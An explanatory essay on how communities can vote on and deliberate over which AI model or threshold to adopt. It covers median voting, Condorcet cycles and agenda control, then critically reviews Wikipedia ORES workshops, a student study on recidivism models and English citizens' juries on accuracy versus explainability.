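The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. It requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. The median favourite then beats every other option if the number of voters is odd, and beats or ties with each of them if the number is even. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives a short proof similar to the example.

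The median also gives nobody a reason to lie. If the group used the average of the five thresholds, which is 0.55, the editor who wants 0.75 could raise it to 0.6 by claiming to want 1.0. The same lie would leave the median at 0.5. If the editor who wants 0.4 claimed to want 0.6, the median would rise to 0.6, which is worse for that editor.

Whoever sends out the invitations has some control over the result, because two more newcomers who want 0.9 would raise the median to 0.75. A community worried about false accusations could also give newcomers some protection by using a position above the median. Elkind and colleagues note that any fixed position in the order resists lying as well as the median does. The group could agree in advance to take the fourth-lowest of the five thresholds, here 0.75. A lower threshold could then win only if four of the five editors wanted one.

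Black's result assumes head-to-head votes, or a rule that takes the median of everyone's favourites. Most people are more used to a ballot on which each voter marks one option and the option with the most votes wins. Nine editors of the invented encyclopedia might split three for the low threshold, two for the middle and four for the high. The high threshold would win on that ballot, although the middle one would beat it 5–4 and the low one 6–3 head to head. The middle threshold would win here on ranked ballots, whether the organiser counts them pair by pair or awards points, as in the Borda count that one food-donation service uses.

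Majority voting works equally well for separately trained models, calibrated or not, if people care only about the total number of each type of error. If one model makes more wrong flags and another misses more edits, the two are equally good at exactly one ratio of the harm of a missed edit to that of a wrong flag. People whose ratios fall on the same side of that value prefer the same model. Elkind and colleagues call such preferences single-crossing and show that, with an odd number of voters, the majority ranks all the options exactly as the middle voter does. If the winning model were too expensive to run, the five editors could therefore adopt the second choice of the editor with the 1:1 ratio without voting again.

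### A voting cycle

People can also disagree about disparity. Suppose half the good edits come from newcomers and half from experienced editors, so that a difference in counts between the two groups is a fair measure of disparity. A developer offers three models.

| Model | Good edits wrongly flagged | Damaging edits missed | Extra wrong flags on newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 30 |
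| B | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 10 |

All three are Pareto-optimal. Three people have to choose one, and each adds up the numbers in a row but counts one column three times:

- An experienced editor triples the wrong flags, gets totals of 180, 220 and 200, and ranks the models A, C, B.
- A patroller triples the missed edits, gets 160, 140 and 180, and ranks them B, A, C.
- A newcomer triples the disparity, gets 160, 140 and 120, and ranks them C, B, A.

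A beats C by two votes to one, C beats B by two to one, and B beats A by two to one. Whichever model the group adopts, a majority would prefer another. This is a Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each person's ranking is consistent. The models cannot be arranged on a line so that each person likes models less the further they are, in either direction, from their favorite. The middle model on such a line would be nobody's last choice, but here each model is somebody's last choice.

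If the group votes on one pair at a time, the order of the votes decides the winner. Starting with A against B eliminates A, and C then beats B. Starting with B against C eliminates B, and A then beats C. Starting with A against C eliminates C, and B then beats A. A chair who knows everyone's ranking can therefore get any of the three models chosen by proper majority votes, just by setting the order. The Borda count doesn't help either, since it produces a three-way tie.

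It is unclear how often cycles occur in practice, though Elkind and colleagues cite several studies that found few in real elections. Communities choosing models may be more or less prone to them, depending on how many criteria they care about and how differently members combine those criteria.

### What discussion could add

The three people could avoid the cycle without agreeing on a model. Suppose discussion persuades them all that a wrong flag and a missed edit are equally bad, but they still disagree about disparity. Anyone who gives disparity less weight than the errors ranks the models A, B, C, and anyone who gives it more weight ranks them C, B, A. Nobody puts B last, so a cycle is impossible and the majority chooses either A or C.

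Political theorists call this meta-agreement, or agreement about what is in dispute. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether deliberation makes preferences more single-peaked. They used nine Deliberative Polls covering thirteen issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the British monarchy. In each poll, researchers interviewed a random sample of the public and sent participants balanced briefing materials. Participants then spent a weekend in moderated small groups and in question sessions with experts who disagreed with each other. Participants ranked the same three to five options before and after deliberating.

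The study measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one ordering of the options along a line. That share rose by an average of 0.101, or about ten percentage points. It rose by an average of 0.141 on seven obscure issues, such as which electricity sources a Texas utility should use, and 0.116 on three issues of middling prominence. On the three most prominent issues, which people had already argued about at length, the share was essentially unchanged (−0.006). The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came in New Haven, Connecticut, on whether towns should share tax revenue. The options there ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

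List and colleagues had usable knowledge tests for ten of the thirteen issues. On these, the share rose by an average of 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end and 0.052 among those who knew less. In the Australian poll on whether to become a republic, the share fell from 0.860 to 0.682 in the less knowledgeable half. Participants didn't simply converge on the same favourite, since an index of agreement on first choices fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four issues.

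In an experiment within the New Haven poll, half the participants discussed tax revenue first and half discussed the local airport first. In both halves, most or all of the rise on tax revenue came around the time they discussed it, so reading the briefing at home can't explain much of it. But the expert sessions and small groups took place in the same period, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

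These results are encouraging for model selection, because the error rates of an edit classifier are about as obscure as Texas electricity policy. But the samples ranged from 132 to 343 people, while a community panel may have a dozen. On all thirteen issues, one option could already beat or tie with every other before deliberation, so the results don't show whether discussion can produce such an option when none exists.

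The change in winners may matter more in practice. On eight of the thirteen issues, the option that could beat all the others was different after the weekend. In two of the Texas polls, it switched from new wind and solar plants to conservation. In Australia, it switched from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament. Direct election remained the winner among 227 people from the original sample who had not attended, but they were not a randomly chosen control group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

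Deliberation can also create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) reports this tendency in computer simulations where participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, whether or not they reached meta-agreement. Real people may behave differently, but a panel of patrollers and newcomers with a history of quarrels might be similarly biased. Critics of consensus would add that a shared way of framing the dispute can exclude someone, such as a newcomer who objects to being scored at all.

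### The power to draw up the list

If a developer offers the five editors only thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, four vote for 0.75. The developer can then truthfully say that 80% of the community chose 0.75, even though 0.5 would have beaten it 3–2.

The developer can make any of the three models in the cycle win by leaving out one of the others. The group chooses C if A is left out, A if B is left out, and B if C is left out. Each vote looks decisive, and people who see only two models can't tell that there was a cycle. The problem grows with the number of options. In the 1970s Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved that when policies can vary freely along several dimensions, a well-chosen series of majority votes can in most cases lead from any policy to any other.

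Letting members add candidates is an obvious remedy, and it works well when the options lie on a line, because somebody can add 0.5 to the developer's list and it wins. It is less safe when cycles are possible. If the list contains only B and C, C wins, but the experienced editor can prevent that by adding A, which beats C. The group would therefore need to settle the list and the voting rule before anyone knows how the others will vote.

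Adding "no model" to the list need not cause cycles. Using no model produces the same errors as setting a threshold so high that nothing gets flagged, so it sits at the high-threshold end of the line. Cycles can arise if people have other reasons to refuse a model, such as privacy or cost, because those reasons add another dimension.

### Voting at every stage of development

Most of the decisions that shape the list come long before any vote on finished models. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose giving affected people a say in those decisions as well, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences. They go through the development of an AI system stage by stage and match each decision to a type of voting problem that theorists have already studied:

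- Before development starts, people decide whether to allow the system for this purpose. They can vote yes or no, or set conditions that the finished system must meet.
- For training data, they say what mix of sources they want, and a formula combines their answers into target proportions.
- When people disagree about the right label for an example, such as whether an edit is damaging, a voting rule can settle on one label or preserve the disagreement as a set of proportions.
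- For the type of model and its training settings, they choose one option from several, as in an ordinary election.
- For the values that guide a chatbot, they elect a set of principles, much as voters elect a committee.

Setting conditions for approving a model is closest to choosing among candidate models. For example, a community might approve a filter for job applications only if its bias stays below a limit. Bachmann and colleagues suggest choosing a small set of measures by vote, then using medians to set the limits so that extreme or dishonest answers have little influence. They know of no method for choosing the measures and limits together, and describe this as an open problem.

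Setting limits one at a time can rule out every model, even when each member of the group is happy with one of them. In the encyclopedia example, suppose each of the three people sets their upper limits at the figures of their favourite model. The median limits are then 50 wrong flags, 30 missed edits and a disparity of 20. Model A exceeds the limit on disparity, B the limit on wrong flags, and C the limit on missed edits.

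Bachmann and colleagues consider letting the public vote on the type of model only among options powerful enough to do the task, or letting it veto unacceptable options instead of choosing freely. They recognise that developers can easily use technical requirements as a reason to ignore the public altogether. Limiting the vote on technical grounds leaves the developer with as much power over the list of options as before, unless someone independent checks which options are unworkable.

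The framework also includes tests for a finished system that takes people's stated preferences as input. Nobody should get a worse result by stating their preferences than by keeping quiet, and the outcome should be Pareto-optimal, with each person's preferences counted as a criterion. Complex systems will sometimes fail, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often they do. A practical version checks whether people prefer the system's output with or without the public's input. Equal treatment is a weaker test than it sounds, because a system that ignores everybody passes it.

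Bachmann and colleagues did not test this proposal with any community, and they neither design nor evaluate a specific procedure. They leave open who counts as a stakeholder, how much weight each group should get, and how people without technical training could express useful preferences about technical choices. They expect that many decisions will need deliberation first so that people can form an informed view, and they say explicitly that democracy should not be reduced to adding up preferences. Their framework also does not cover monitoring and maintaining systems already in use, although a model that meets the community's limits at launch may later violate them.

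## Workshop studies with Wikipedia editors and students

Shen and colleagues tested deliberation on ORES, a system that the Wikipedia community was using. In four online workshops, they asked 15 Wikipedia editors to discuss how ORES should flag edits and to choose a model together. After the discussions, fewer editors considered overall accuracy a priority, and at least one had switched models after listening to the others. Two of the four groups agreed on a choice. The study doesn't report that Wikipedia used either group's choice.

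### ORES and its thresholds

People edit English Wikipedia about 142,000 times a day, and their edits go live before anyone reviews them. Halfaker and Geiger estimate that reading all 290,000 daily edits across Wikipedia's language editions, at a hurried ten a minute, would take 483 hours of work a day. A classifier that lets patrollers skip 90% of edits would cut this to about 48 hours.

Before ORES, few people could build such a classifier, because it took programming skill, spare time and expensive servers. In 15 years, only three projects had scored edits live for a whole language edition. Most early tools were built by or for volunteers who fought vandalism and cared most about removing damage quickly, while tools for helping beginners lagged behind.

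A small team at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, built ORES to spread this work more widely. The team hosted the models as a web service, so volunteers could write tools that sent in an edit and got back a score. By 2020 the service had 110 classifiers covering 44 languages. Some detect damaging edits and others detect edits made in good faith. The team separated the two after patrollers explained that they would respond differently to a vandal and a confused beginner. Every new model needed the team's approval, but anybody could use the scores, at any threshold.

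For one English-language model, a threshold of 0.299 caught 75% of damaging edits while flagging 12% of all edits. Out of every 1,000 edits, patrollers would have 120 to read, of which about 26 would be damaging, and they would miss about nine other damaging edits. Lowering the threshold catches more damaging edits but gives patrollers more to read. In an example from Wikimedia, a threshold of 0.148 catches 91% of damaging edits but flags about 26% of all edits.

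A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia wrote PatruBOT, a bot that undid every edit with an ORES score above a badly chosen threshold. Confused editors began asking the ORES team why ORES did not like their edits. According to Halfaker and Geiger, the bot was far too sensitive and undid many good edits. Spanish editors collected its mistakes on wiki pages, discussed them, and agreed that the bot should stop until somebody fixed it. An administrator then blocked its account. Another bot, SeroBOT, took over in 2018 with a higher threshold.

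Here a community's discussion changed the threshold of a live system without a toolkit or help from the ORES team, but only after editors had suffered the errors. The discussion's contribution is also hard to judge, since a quick vote among annoyed editors would probably have stopped the bot too.

Editors have also influenced the choice of trained models. After complaints that ORES was biased against unregistered editors, the team rescored a set of edits as if unregistered people or newcomers had made all of them. The type of classifier then in use flagged nearly every edit as damaging. Another type, which the team was already considering, could still separate good edits from bad ones, and the English damage model later used it. On Basque Wikipedia, a volunteer asked the team to remove some features from a model that rates articles. The new version did slightly worse on the formal tests,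 but editors said it matched their idea of quality better.

Dutch editors at first strongly opposed a model for rating articles because they doubted an algorithm could measure what they cared about. They became much more receptive after learning that the model could use their own quality scale and that nobody would have to see its ratings, and they approved a trial. Ciell Brusse, the editor who had raised the idea with them, later co-authored the workshop study.

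### The Model Card Authoring Toolkit

The Spanish editors had a list of PatruBOT's mistakes to discuss. A community choosing a threshold before anything goes wrong needs another way to see what each option would do. Shen and colleagues designed the Model Card Authoring Toolkit to provide one. They took the community's likely goals of catching poor edits, avoiding flagging good ones, and treating different groups of editors fairly from research by Smith, Yu and colleagues on what Wikipedia's stakeholders value in ORES.

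The toolkit has three parts:

- The authoring tool, which builds on an earlier interface for exploring ORES, has two panels. In one, a participant tries different thresholds and sees how the errors change overall and for newcomers, experienced editors and unregistered editors. In the other, the participant explains the choice. The tool then combines the figures and the reasons into a model card.
- The comparison table sets the participants' chosen models side by side, with the main figures for each and an explanation of how it would affect different groups.
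- The deliberation protocol sets out a briefing on ORES, a discussion and a writing task. The group discusses what a good outcome would be, what each model's strengths and weaknesses are, and which model to choose. It then writes down general principles for ORES's developers, followed by a proposal. A group that can't agree may propose up to three models.

Each workshop had five steps:

1. Participants filled in a survey about their role on Wikipedia and their views of ORES.
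2. Each participant used the authoring tool to choose a model and make a card for it.
3. The group used the comparison table to discuss which model to recommend.
4. The group wrote its proposal.
5. Participants filled in a second survey.

The toolkit's "models" are largely different thresholds on ORES scores. Participants could trade missed damage against wrong flags, but they could not ask for a classifier with other features or better training data. Within that range, they had real control over which thresholds were compared because the comparison table contained their own picks, so a developer who wanted a high threshold could not have got it just by leaving out the lower ones.

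Shen and colleagues held two Zoom workshops with Dutch editors and two with English ones, each lasting two to three hours. They recruited nine Dutch and six English editors through mailing lists, a Wikipedia forum and personal contacts, and offered each a $30 gift card. They asked every group to choose a model for Recent Changes, a page where editors review the latest edits.

The study had no control group, such as participants who read the comparison table without discussing it. A change between the two surveys could therefore come from the briefing, the authoring tool or the conversation.

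The groups also lacked newcomers, the people whom wrong flags hurt most. Of the fourteen participants who gave details about themselves, eight had been on Wikipedia for at least seven years. The least experienced had been there for six months and was already an administrator. One experienced Dutch editor did argue for protecting newcomers, who were otherwise represented only in the figures. Some people who had signed up dropped out because they couldn't spare the time. Two participants in the first English workshop had very unstable connections, and one had to leave to buy phone credit.

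### What changed in the editors' answers

Fourteen of the 15 editors completed the surveys.

| Survey answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Editors who made overall accuracy a priority | 9 | 5 |
| Average number of priorities | 4.89 | 3.67 |
| Self-rated understanding of ORES, out of 10 | 5.36 | 7.64 |
| Trust in ORES, out of 10 | 6.5 | 7.36 |

The drop in support for accuracy makes sense, since a model that flags nothing can still be highly accurate. But the toolkit was designed to point out such trade-offs, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

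The sample is also too small to rule out chance. If exactly four editors changed their answer about accuracy, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would move the same way one time in eight. Shen and colleagues say the sample does not support statistical inference.

The average numbers of priorities, 4.89 and 3.67, look wrong because fourteen people who each tick a whole number of boxes cannot produce them. Totals of 44 and 33 divided by nine would give these figures. Perhaps the survey listed nine priorities and the averages are votes per priority, in which case editors went from choosing about 3.1 priorities each, on average, to 2.4. The number fell either way, which Shen and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that the editors' goals were converging. But editors can shorten their lists and still agree less than before, for example if one keeps only accuracy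 and another keeps only fairness to newcomers.

Self-rated understanding rose the most, though people can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do. According to its research page, *Facilitating Public Deliberation of Algorithmic Decisions*, the project initially planned to measure the quality of the decision and of the deliberation, as well as participants' satisfaction. The published surveys measured satisfaction with ORES, and the results include no score for the quality of the groups' decisions.

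### How the discussions went

The clearest example of an editor changing their choice comes from the second Dutch workshop. They had picked a model because it was accurate and reduced the workload. After hearing that the administrators did not like this option, the editor said, "I would rather choose model 2."

Administrators do a lot of the moderating, so the editor may have learned from them how flags affect their work. Or the editor may have given way to people with more authority, as Sanders's criticism of deliberation would predict. The quoted remark mentions only the administrators' preference, not their reasons, so it fits both explanations. A secret ballot after the discussion would have helped to tell them apart.

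In the second English workshop, one editor reviewed Recent Changes only occasionally and wanted few false positives, to be disturbed as little as possible. Another wanted ORES to show her many edits so that she could judge each one herself, but she thought new moderators should get fewer flags because they make more mistakes and could feel overwhelmed. By the end, the first editor was willing to accept a slightly lower threshold, reasoning that most people who look at Recent Changes are probably inexperienced. Both editors were now considering less experienced reviewers, but a lower threshold would give those reviewers more flags, and the editors did not settle which threshold would suit them.

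The authoring tool recorded what each editor chose before the discussion, so Shen and colleagues could have measured such changes more fully by asking for another private choice afterwards. They do not say how many editors switched, or which thresholds the two successful groups agreed on. The only evidence that discussion changed anyone's choice of model is a few quoted remarks.

Editors disagreed partly because they had different working habits, which a single threshold doesn't accommodate well. One Dutch editor would have chosen a different colleague's model depending on whether they had six hours to spare, one hour, or even less. An English editor said the group was struggling to find a default because reviewers want such different things. Wikimedia had already drawn up a menu that would let each editor choose whether ORES flags edits that "may", "likely" or "very likely" have problems,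 with the middle level as the default. With such a menu, a group's choice matters mainly for people who never change the setting. But when a bot like PatruBOT uses a threshold, every editor is subject to it.

The Dutch groups proposed two ways to deal with the conflict. One editor suggested marking edits like a traffic light, with red above a high threshold, green below a low one, and orange in between. This option was not on the list, so it supports the argument that discussion can produce new options, although Wikimedia's menu had similar levels. Another editor compared the task to the "polder model", the Dutch tradition of making economic policy by compromise, and suggested starting from the average of everyone's choices. The average is a harmless starting point for discussion, but using it as the final rule would reward people for exaggerating.

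One Dutch participant asked, "Do we really need ORES?" The question was reasonable for the Dutch community. Most Dutch editors live in the same time zone, many know each other, and eight to ten patrollers already check every edit by an unregistered user. Dutch Wikipedia gets about 6,000 edits a day. At ten edits a minute, people could read them all in ten hours, or about an hour for each patroller. Shen and colleagues put the English total at 160,000 edits a day, which would take about 267 hours at the same speed. However, the protocol asked each group to propose one to three models and did not list "none" as an option.

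In an English workshop, a participant worried that ORES might not recognise terms from the culture of places such as Tamil Nadu, in India. A new threshold can't solve that problem. Halfaker and Geiger describe a similar problem on Italian Wikipedia, where ORES treated "ha", a form of the verb "to have" in Italian, as a sign of vandalism because it suggests laughter in English. Italian editors found the mistake by sorting false positives into themes, and the ORES team took the word off its list and deployed an improved model. The workshop group included the English participant's concern in its principles for future designers, but the study does not report what happened to it after that.

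### Confusion about the two kinds of error

Participants spent a fair amount of time on the terms "false positive" and "false negative". One eventually explained a false positive to the others as a positive COVID test in someone who doesn't have COVID.

Shen and colleagues themselves reverse the standard meanings of false positives and false negatives when they explain the trade-offs in their paper. They describe minimising false positives as catching all the damaging edits, and minimising false negatives as not labelling good edits as damaging.

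The editors' quoted remarks mostly follow the standard usage. For example, the English editor who wanted fewer interruptions asked for fewer false positives. But if the materials for participants had contained the same mistake, someone who wanted to protect newcomers from wrong flags could have chosen a threshold that produced more wrong flags. "Good edits wrongly flagged" and "damaging edits missed" would have been much safer labels.

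### From a group's choice to a model in use

After the workshops, four fewer editors made accuracy a priority and two groups had a joint proposal. No one had promised to act on it, so the workshops did not necessarily change the model that Wikipedia uses. Shen and colleagues describe the project as a proof of concept and leave bringing such decisions into AI development to future work.

The Spanish editors were in a much stronger position than the workshop groups. As soon as the editors agreed, an administrator could block PatruBOT's account, and the bot's owner could not overrule them. Researchers recruited the workshop groups, which had about three to five members each and could not speak for the 40,000 active editors of English Wikipedia. To change the default on Recent Changes, the groups would have had to persuade the wider community or the staff who run the software.

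Newer models have since replaced ORES. In *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, Wikimedia staff discussed using a single threshold for every language edition, partly because separate thresholds could be hard to maintain. A threshold that suited both the Dutch and the English groups would have been hard to find, because the two communities check edits so differently.

### Students choosing a model for the courts

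Three of the same researchers had already tried a similar exercise with students. In *Value Cards*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked students at Carnegie Mellon University to choose a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The final data cover 56 students in 14 teams, who took part over Zoom during one class.

The students could choose from eight models, which the researchers had built to balance accuracy, the two kinds of error, and disparity between Black and white defendants in different ways. The models differed in more than their thresholds. The figures for four of them show how much they varied. The last two columns give the gap between Black and white defendants, in percentage points.

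| Model | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Gap in wrong flags | Gap in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.4% | 10.1% | 65.2% | 9.4 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 64.1% | 31.9% | 42.8% | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 66.7% | 1.9% | 90.5% | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 67.6% | 30.6% | 35.6% | 18.9 | 23.2 |

Models 5 and 6 have almost the same accuracy. Model 5 flags hardly anyone, so it rarely flags people wrongly but misses nine in ten reoffenders. Model 6 flags most reoffenders, but it also wrongly flags 41% of the Black defendants who don't reoffend, compared with 22% of the white ones.

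The gaps in the table are calculated from each group's error rates because some of the gaps printed on the students' cards are wrong. The worst mistake is on the card for Model 3, the most accurate of the eight. It lists a gap of 9 points in missed reoffenders, but the rates on the same card are 77.1% for white defendants and 56.5% for Black defendants, a gap of 20.6 points. A student who relied on the printed gap would have thought the model much fairer than it was. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card's usefulness depends on its writer's integrity, but an honest mistake like this one can also mislead people.

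All the teams received the model cards. Three teams received nothing else, three also received checklists about social values, affected groups and likely harms, four also received persona cards, and four received all three. The persona cards gave each student a role. The judge wanted high accuracy, the defendant few false positives, the community member few false negatives, and the fairness advocate low disparity.

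The students took a quiz, read the cards and each chose a model. They then discussed the options in teams of about four, wrote a joint proposal and answered a survey. A week later they took a second quiz. The average score rose from 0.68 to 0.84 among the 53 students who took both.

The quiz results are better evidence of learning than the editors' ratings of their own understanding, because the quizzes tested whether students could calculate and compare error rates. However, every team held a discussion, so the study can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the cards. The students were also at the start of a course that taught these measures, and the second quiz used a different example, loan applications, so some students might have improved without the exercise.

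The students selected the performance measures they thought most important before and after the exercise. The average number selected rose from 2.3 to 2.8, which Shen and colleagues interpret as a sign that students had recognised a wider range of values. In the later study with Wikipedia editors, the researchers treated a fall in the number of priorities as a sign of convergence. Both interpretations could be right, since students may need to discover new concerns while working editors need to reach a decision. But if both a rise and a fall can count as success, the number of priorities isn't a reliable measure of whether deliberation worked. Which priorities people added or dropped, and whether the priorities of people in the same group became more alike, would be more informative.

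The persona cards had mixed effects. Some students said that playing a defendant made them think about what a wrong prediction could do to someone's life. Others couldn't put themselves in the role, and one became defensive and gave the other personas less attention. In teams without personas, the checklists seem to have made it harder to understand other people's perspectives. Students with checklists rated their understanding at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for those with only the model cards. The students with checklists may have spent their time on the checklist instead of the people it was about.

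Ten of the 14 teams agreed on a model. One of them began with the principle that people are innocent until proven guilty, and so gave a lot of weight to the false positive rate. Shen and colleagues also noticed that many students favoured the most accurate model at first, but came to see accuracy as too narrow a measure during the discussion. This suggests that some changed their choice, but the paper doesn't report how many. Every student had submitted a choice before the discussion, so the researchers could have compared it with the team's decision or with a second private choice, but they report neither comparison.

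Even a large change would have been hard to apply to a real court. The students had no stake in the result, and those with persona cards had instructions about what to want. Only about two of the 56 identified as Black, although the disparities at issue were between Black and white defendants.

One of the four teams that failed to agree explained why. Its members all cared about accuracy and low disparity, but each had personal reasons for worrying more about one kind of error. They wrote that, without more context, they had "no objective basis" for ranking false negatives above false positives. Real defendants and their neighbours could have told them what harm each error does, though they might not have agreed on the ranking either.

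## Citizens' juries that voted between AI systems

Starting in February 2019, two citizens' juries in England spent five days each considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears evidence over several days and then answers a policy question. Both juries voted on the same three systems in four situations. Most jurors gave up explanation for accuracy in medicine but wanted at least some explanation in recruitment and criminal justice.

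### Eighteen jurors, five days, three systems

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned the juries jointly with a patient-safety research centre in Manchester. The ICO wanted the results for guidance it was writing. In 2018 the government had asked it and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to help organisations explain AI decisions to the people affected. *Project explAIn* (2019) reports that the ICO thought surveys and focus groups were less useful than juries for such a complicated subject.

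*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account. The organisers advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and 451 people applied. They chose 18 for Manchester and 18 for Coventry, matching them to the census on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to a national survey on comfort with automation. They turned away anyone with expertise or a special interest in the subject, and paid each juror £500 plus £25 for expenses. Most jurors had answered an advertisement, although the Jefferson Center, the American organisation whose staff led both juries, lists the recruitment as "random selection". People with no interest in the subject, or no spare week, were probably less likely to apply.

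Four expert witnesses spoke on the first two days. One explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, another covered the law, and the other two argued for opposite sides. A three-person oversight panel with no stake in the outcome checked the materials for bias. The researchers who analysed the jurors' reasons did not help design or run the juries.

The jurors spent the next two days on the four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them. In each, an organisation had to choose one of three hypothetical systems.

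| System | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A, an expert system | 75%, below a human expert | Full: people can trace its reasoning from start to end |
| B, a random forest | 85%, level with a human expert | Partial: people know which factors matter, but not how |
| C, a deep learning system | 95%, above a human expert | None |

For each scenario, jurors heard from witnesses and discussed the advantages and disadvantages of each system in small groups. They then voted anonymously and could give up to three reasons.

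### How they voted

| Scenario | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Of the 36 jurors, 33 chose C for kidneys and only eight chose it for criminal justice, so at least 25 must have switched to a more explainable system. A single vote on AI in general would not have shown this switch.

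System A got the most votes in criminal justice, but B might have beaten it head to head. B falls between A and C on a scale from most explained to most accurate, so the eight jurors who chose C would probably prefer B to A. If at least six of them did, B would win by at least 19 votes to 17. Each juror marked only one system, so nobody can check this. A police force that had to install one of the three would have needed ranked ballots to choose.

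The two cities voted similarly except on recruitment. Manchester's jurors split equally, six for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose B, one chose A and three chose C. Van der Veer and colleagues give no reason for the difference, and both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators. Shuffling the 36 votes at random between the cities would produce a gap this large in support for B only about 2% of the time. But a gap could have appeared in any of four scenarios, so this one may still be due to chance.

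It is also possible that somebody in Coventry made a persuasive case for B, or that Coventry's jurors leaned towards B from the start. Each juror had spent days talking to the other 17 in their city, so the votes within a city are not independent, and the study is closer to a sample of two groups than of 36 individuals. An employer who consulted only Coventry would have seen a large majority for B, while consulting only Manchester would have produced a three-way tie.

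### Why the jurors wanted different systems

In the medical scenarios, jurors mostly wanted a correct decision, because a wrong one could kill a patient or waste a kidney. They noted that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. The Coventry jury compared getting a kidney match to winning the lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Jurors still expected doctors to deliver the news and answer questions.

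Many jurors valued explanations in medicine but would not give up accuracy to get them. Thirteen of the 36 thought it at least fairly important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation, yet only three voted for a system that offered one. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but the survey didn't ask them to accept lower accuracy in return, which may help explain the result.

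In recruitment, accuracy mattered less to jurors because they doubted that a job always had one best candidate. An explanation would tell rejected applicants what to improve. In criminal justice, where the debate was most heated, jurors thought an explanation would give offenders something specific to work on and let victims see how the decision came about. Some doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend.

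Jurors used bias as an argument on both sides. Some wanted explanations so that people could spot and challenge decisions based on prejudiced data, while others hoped that system C would remove the prejudices of individual police officers. One juror raised a concern about disparity, worrying that kidney-matching data would favour people who were already healthier. But the three systems differed only in overall accuracy and explanation, so the jurors couldn't choose one that made fewer mistakes about sicker patients, or one that missed fewer strokes but raised more false alarms.

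On the last day, the jurors answered general questions. None thought that every AI decision needs an explanation, and only one wanted explanations in situations where a human would not normally give one. Most thought that where a human would usually explain a decision, an AI decision should come with a similar explanation.

### Discussion before every vote

Van der Veer and colleagues report no vote on the three systems before the discussions. The Jefferson Center's outline puts the questions after deliberation, and the project page, HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, puts the online vote at the end of each scenario. The juries therefore show what people chose after five days of evidence and discussion, but not whether the discussion changed anyone's choice.

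When recruiting jurors, the organisers asked applicants how comfortable they were with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. Their answers are the only relevant evidence from before the juries. Of the 36 people who became jurors, 23 were "not very" or "not at all" comfortable. The 31 and 33 votes for system C in the medical scenarios do not show that jurors changed their minds, because the recruitment question was about removing humans from decisions. Someone could dislike that and still want the most accurate of three automated systems.

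According to HeRC, a health research centre, jurors began with worries about lost jobs and robots taking over, and later recognised benefits such as avoiding human error. Their attitudes to AI may well have warmed, but that doesn't show which system a juror would have picked on the first morning. The organisers already had voting software, so they could easily have taken a private vote before each discussion as well.

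The difference in votes between medicine and the other fields may partly reflect who spoke to the jurors. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker at a stroke charity. In the others, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from any offenders or rejected job applicants.

The ICO also concedes that the wording of the questions may have encouraged jurors to think about the majority, for whom the decision is correct. With system C, one decision in 20 is wrong, and the person affected gets no explanation that might help them contest it. When the ICO showed the results to people from industry, some doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis themselves.

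A jury that resembles the population also differs from a meeting of community stakeholders, because it may include few of the people a system directly affects. Anyone might have a stroke one day, but few people in a cross-section of England are waiting for a kidney or facing prosecution. Most jurors may therefore choose a different system for offenders than offenders themselves would.

### Whether explanation really costs accuracy

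The organisers made up the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, and did not intend them to match the performance of real systems. Some experts think real systems often don't require the trade-off that jurors were given. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of past offences, a carefully built simple model often does as well as a complex one. Her example was a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

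Rudin's argument rests partly on model multiplicity. Among a great many equally accurate models, at least one is likely to be simple enough for people to understand. Simple models can even end up more accurate, because developers can see what has gone wrong and fix it. Rudin also distrusts software that explains an opaque model after the fact, since the explanation may misdescribe how the model works.

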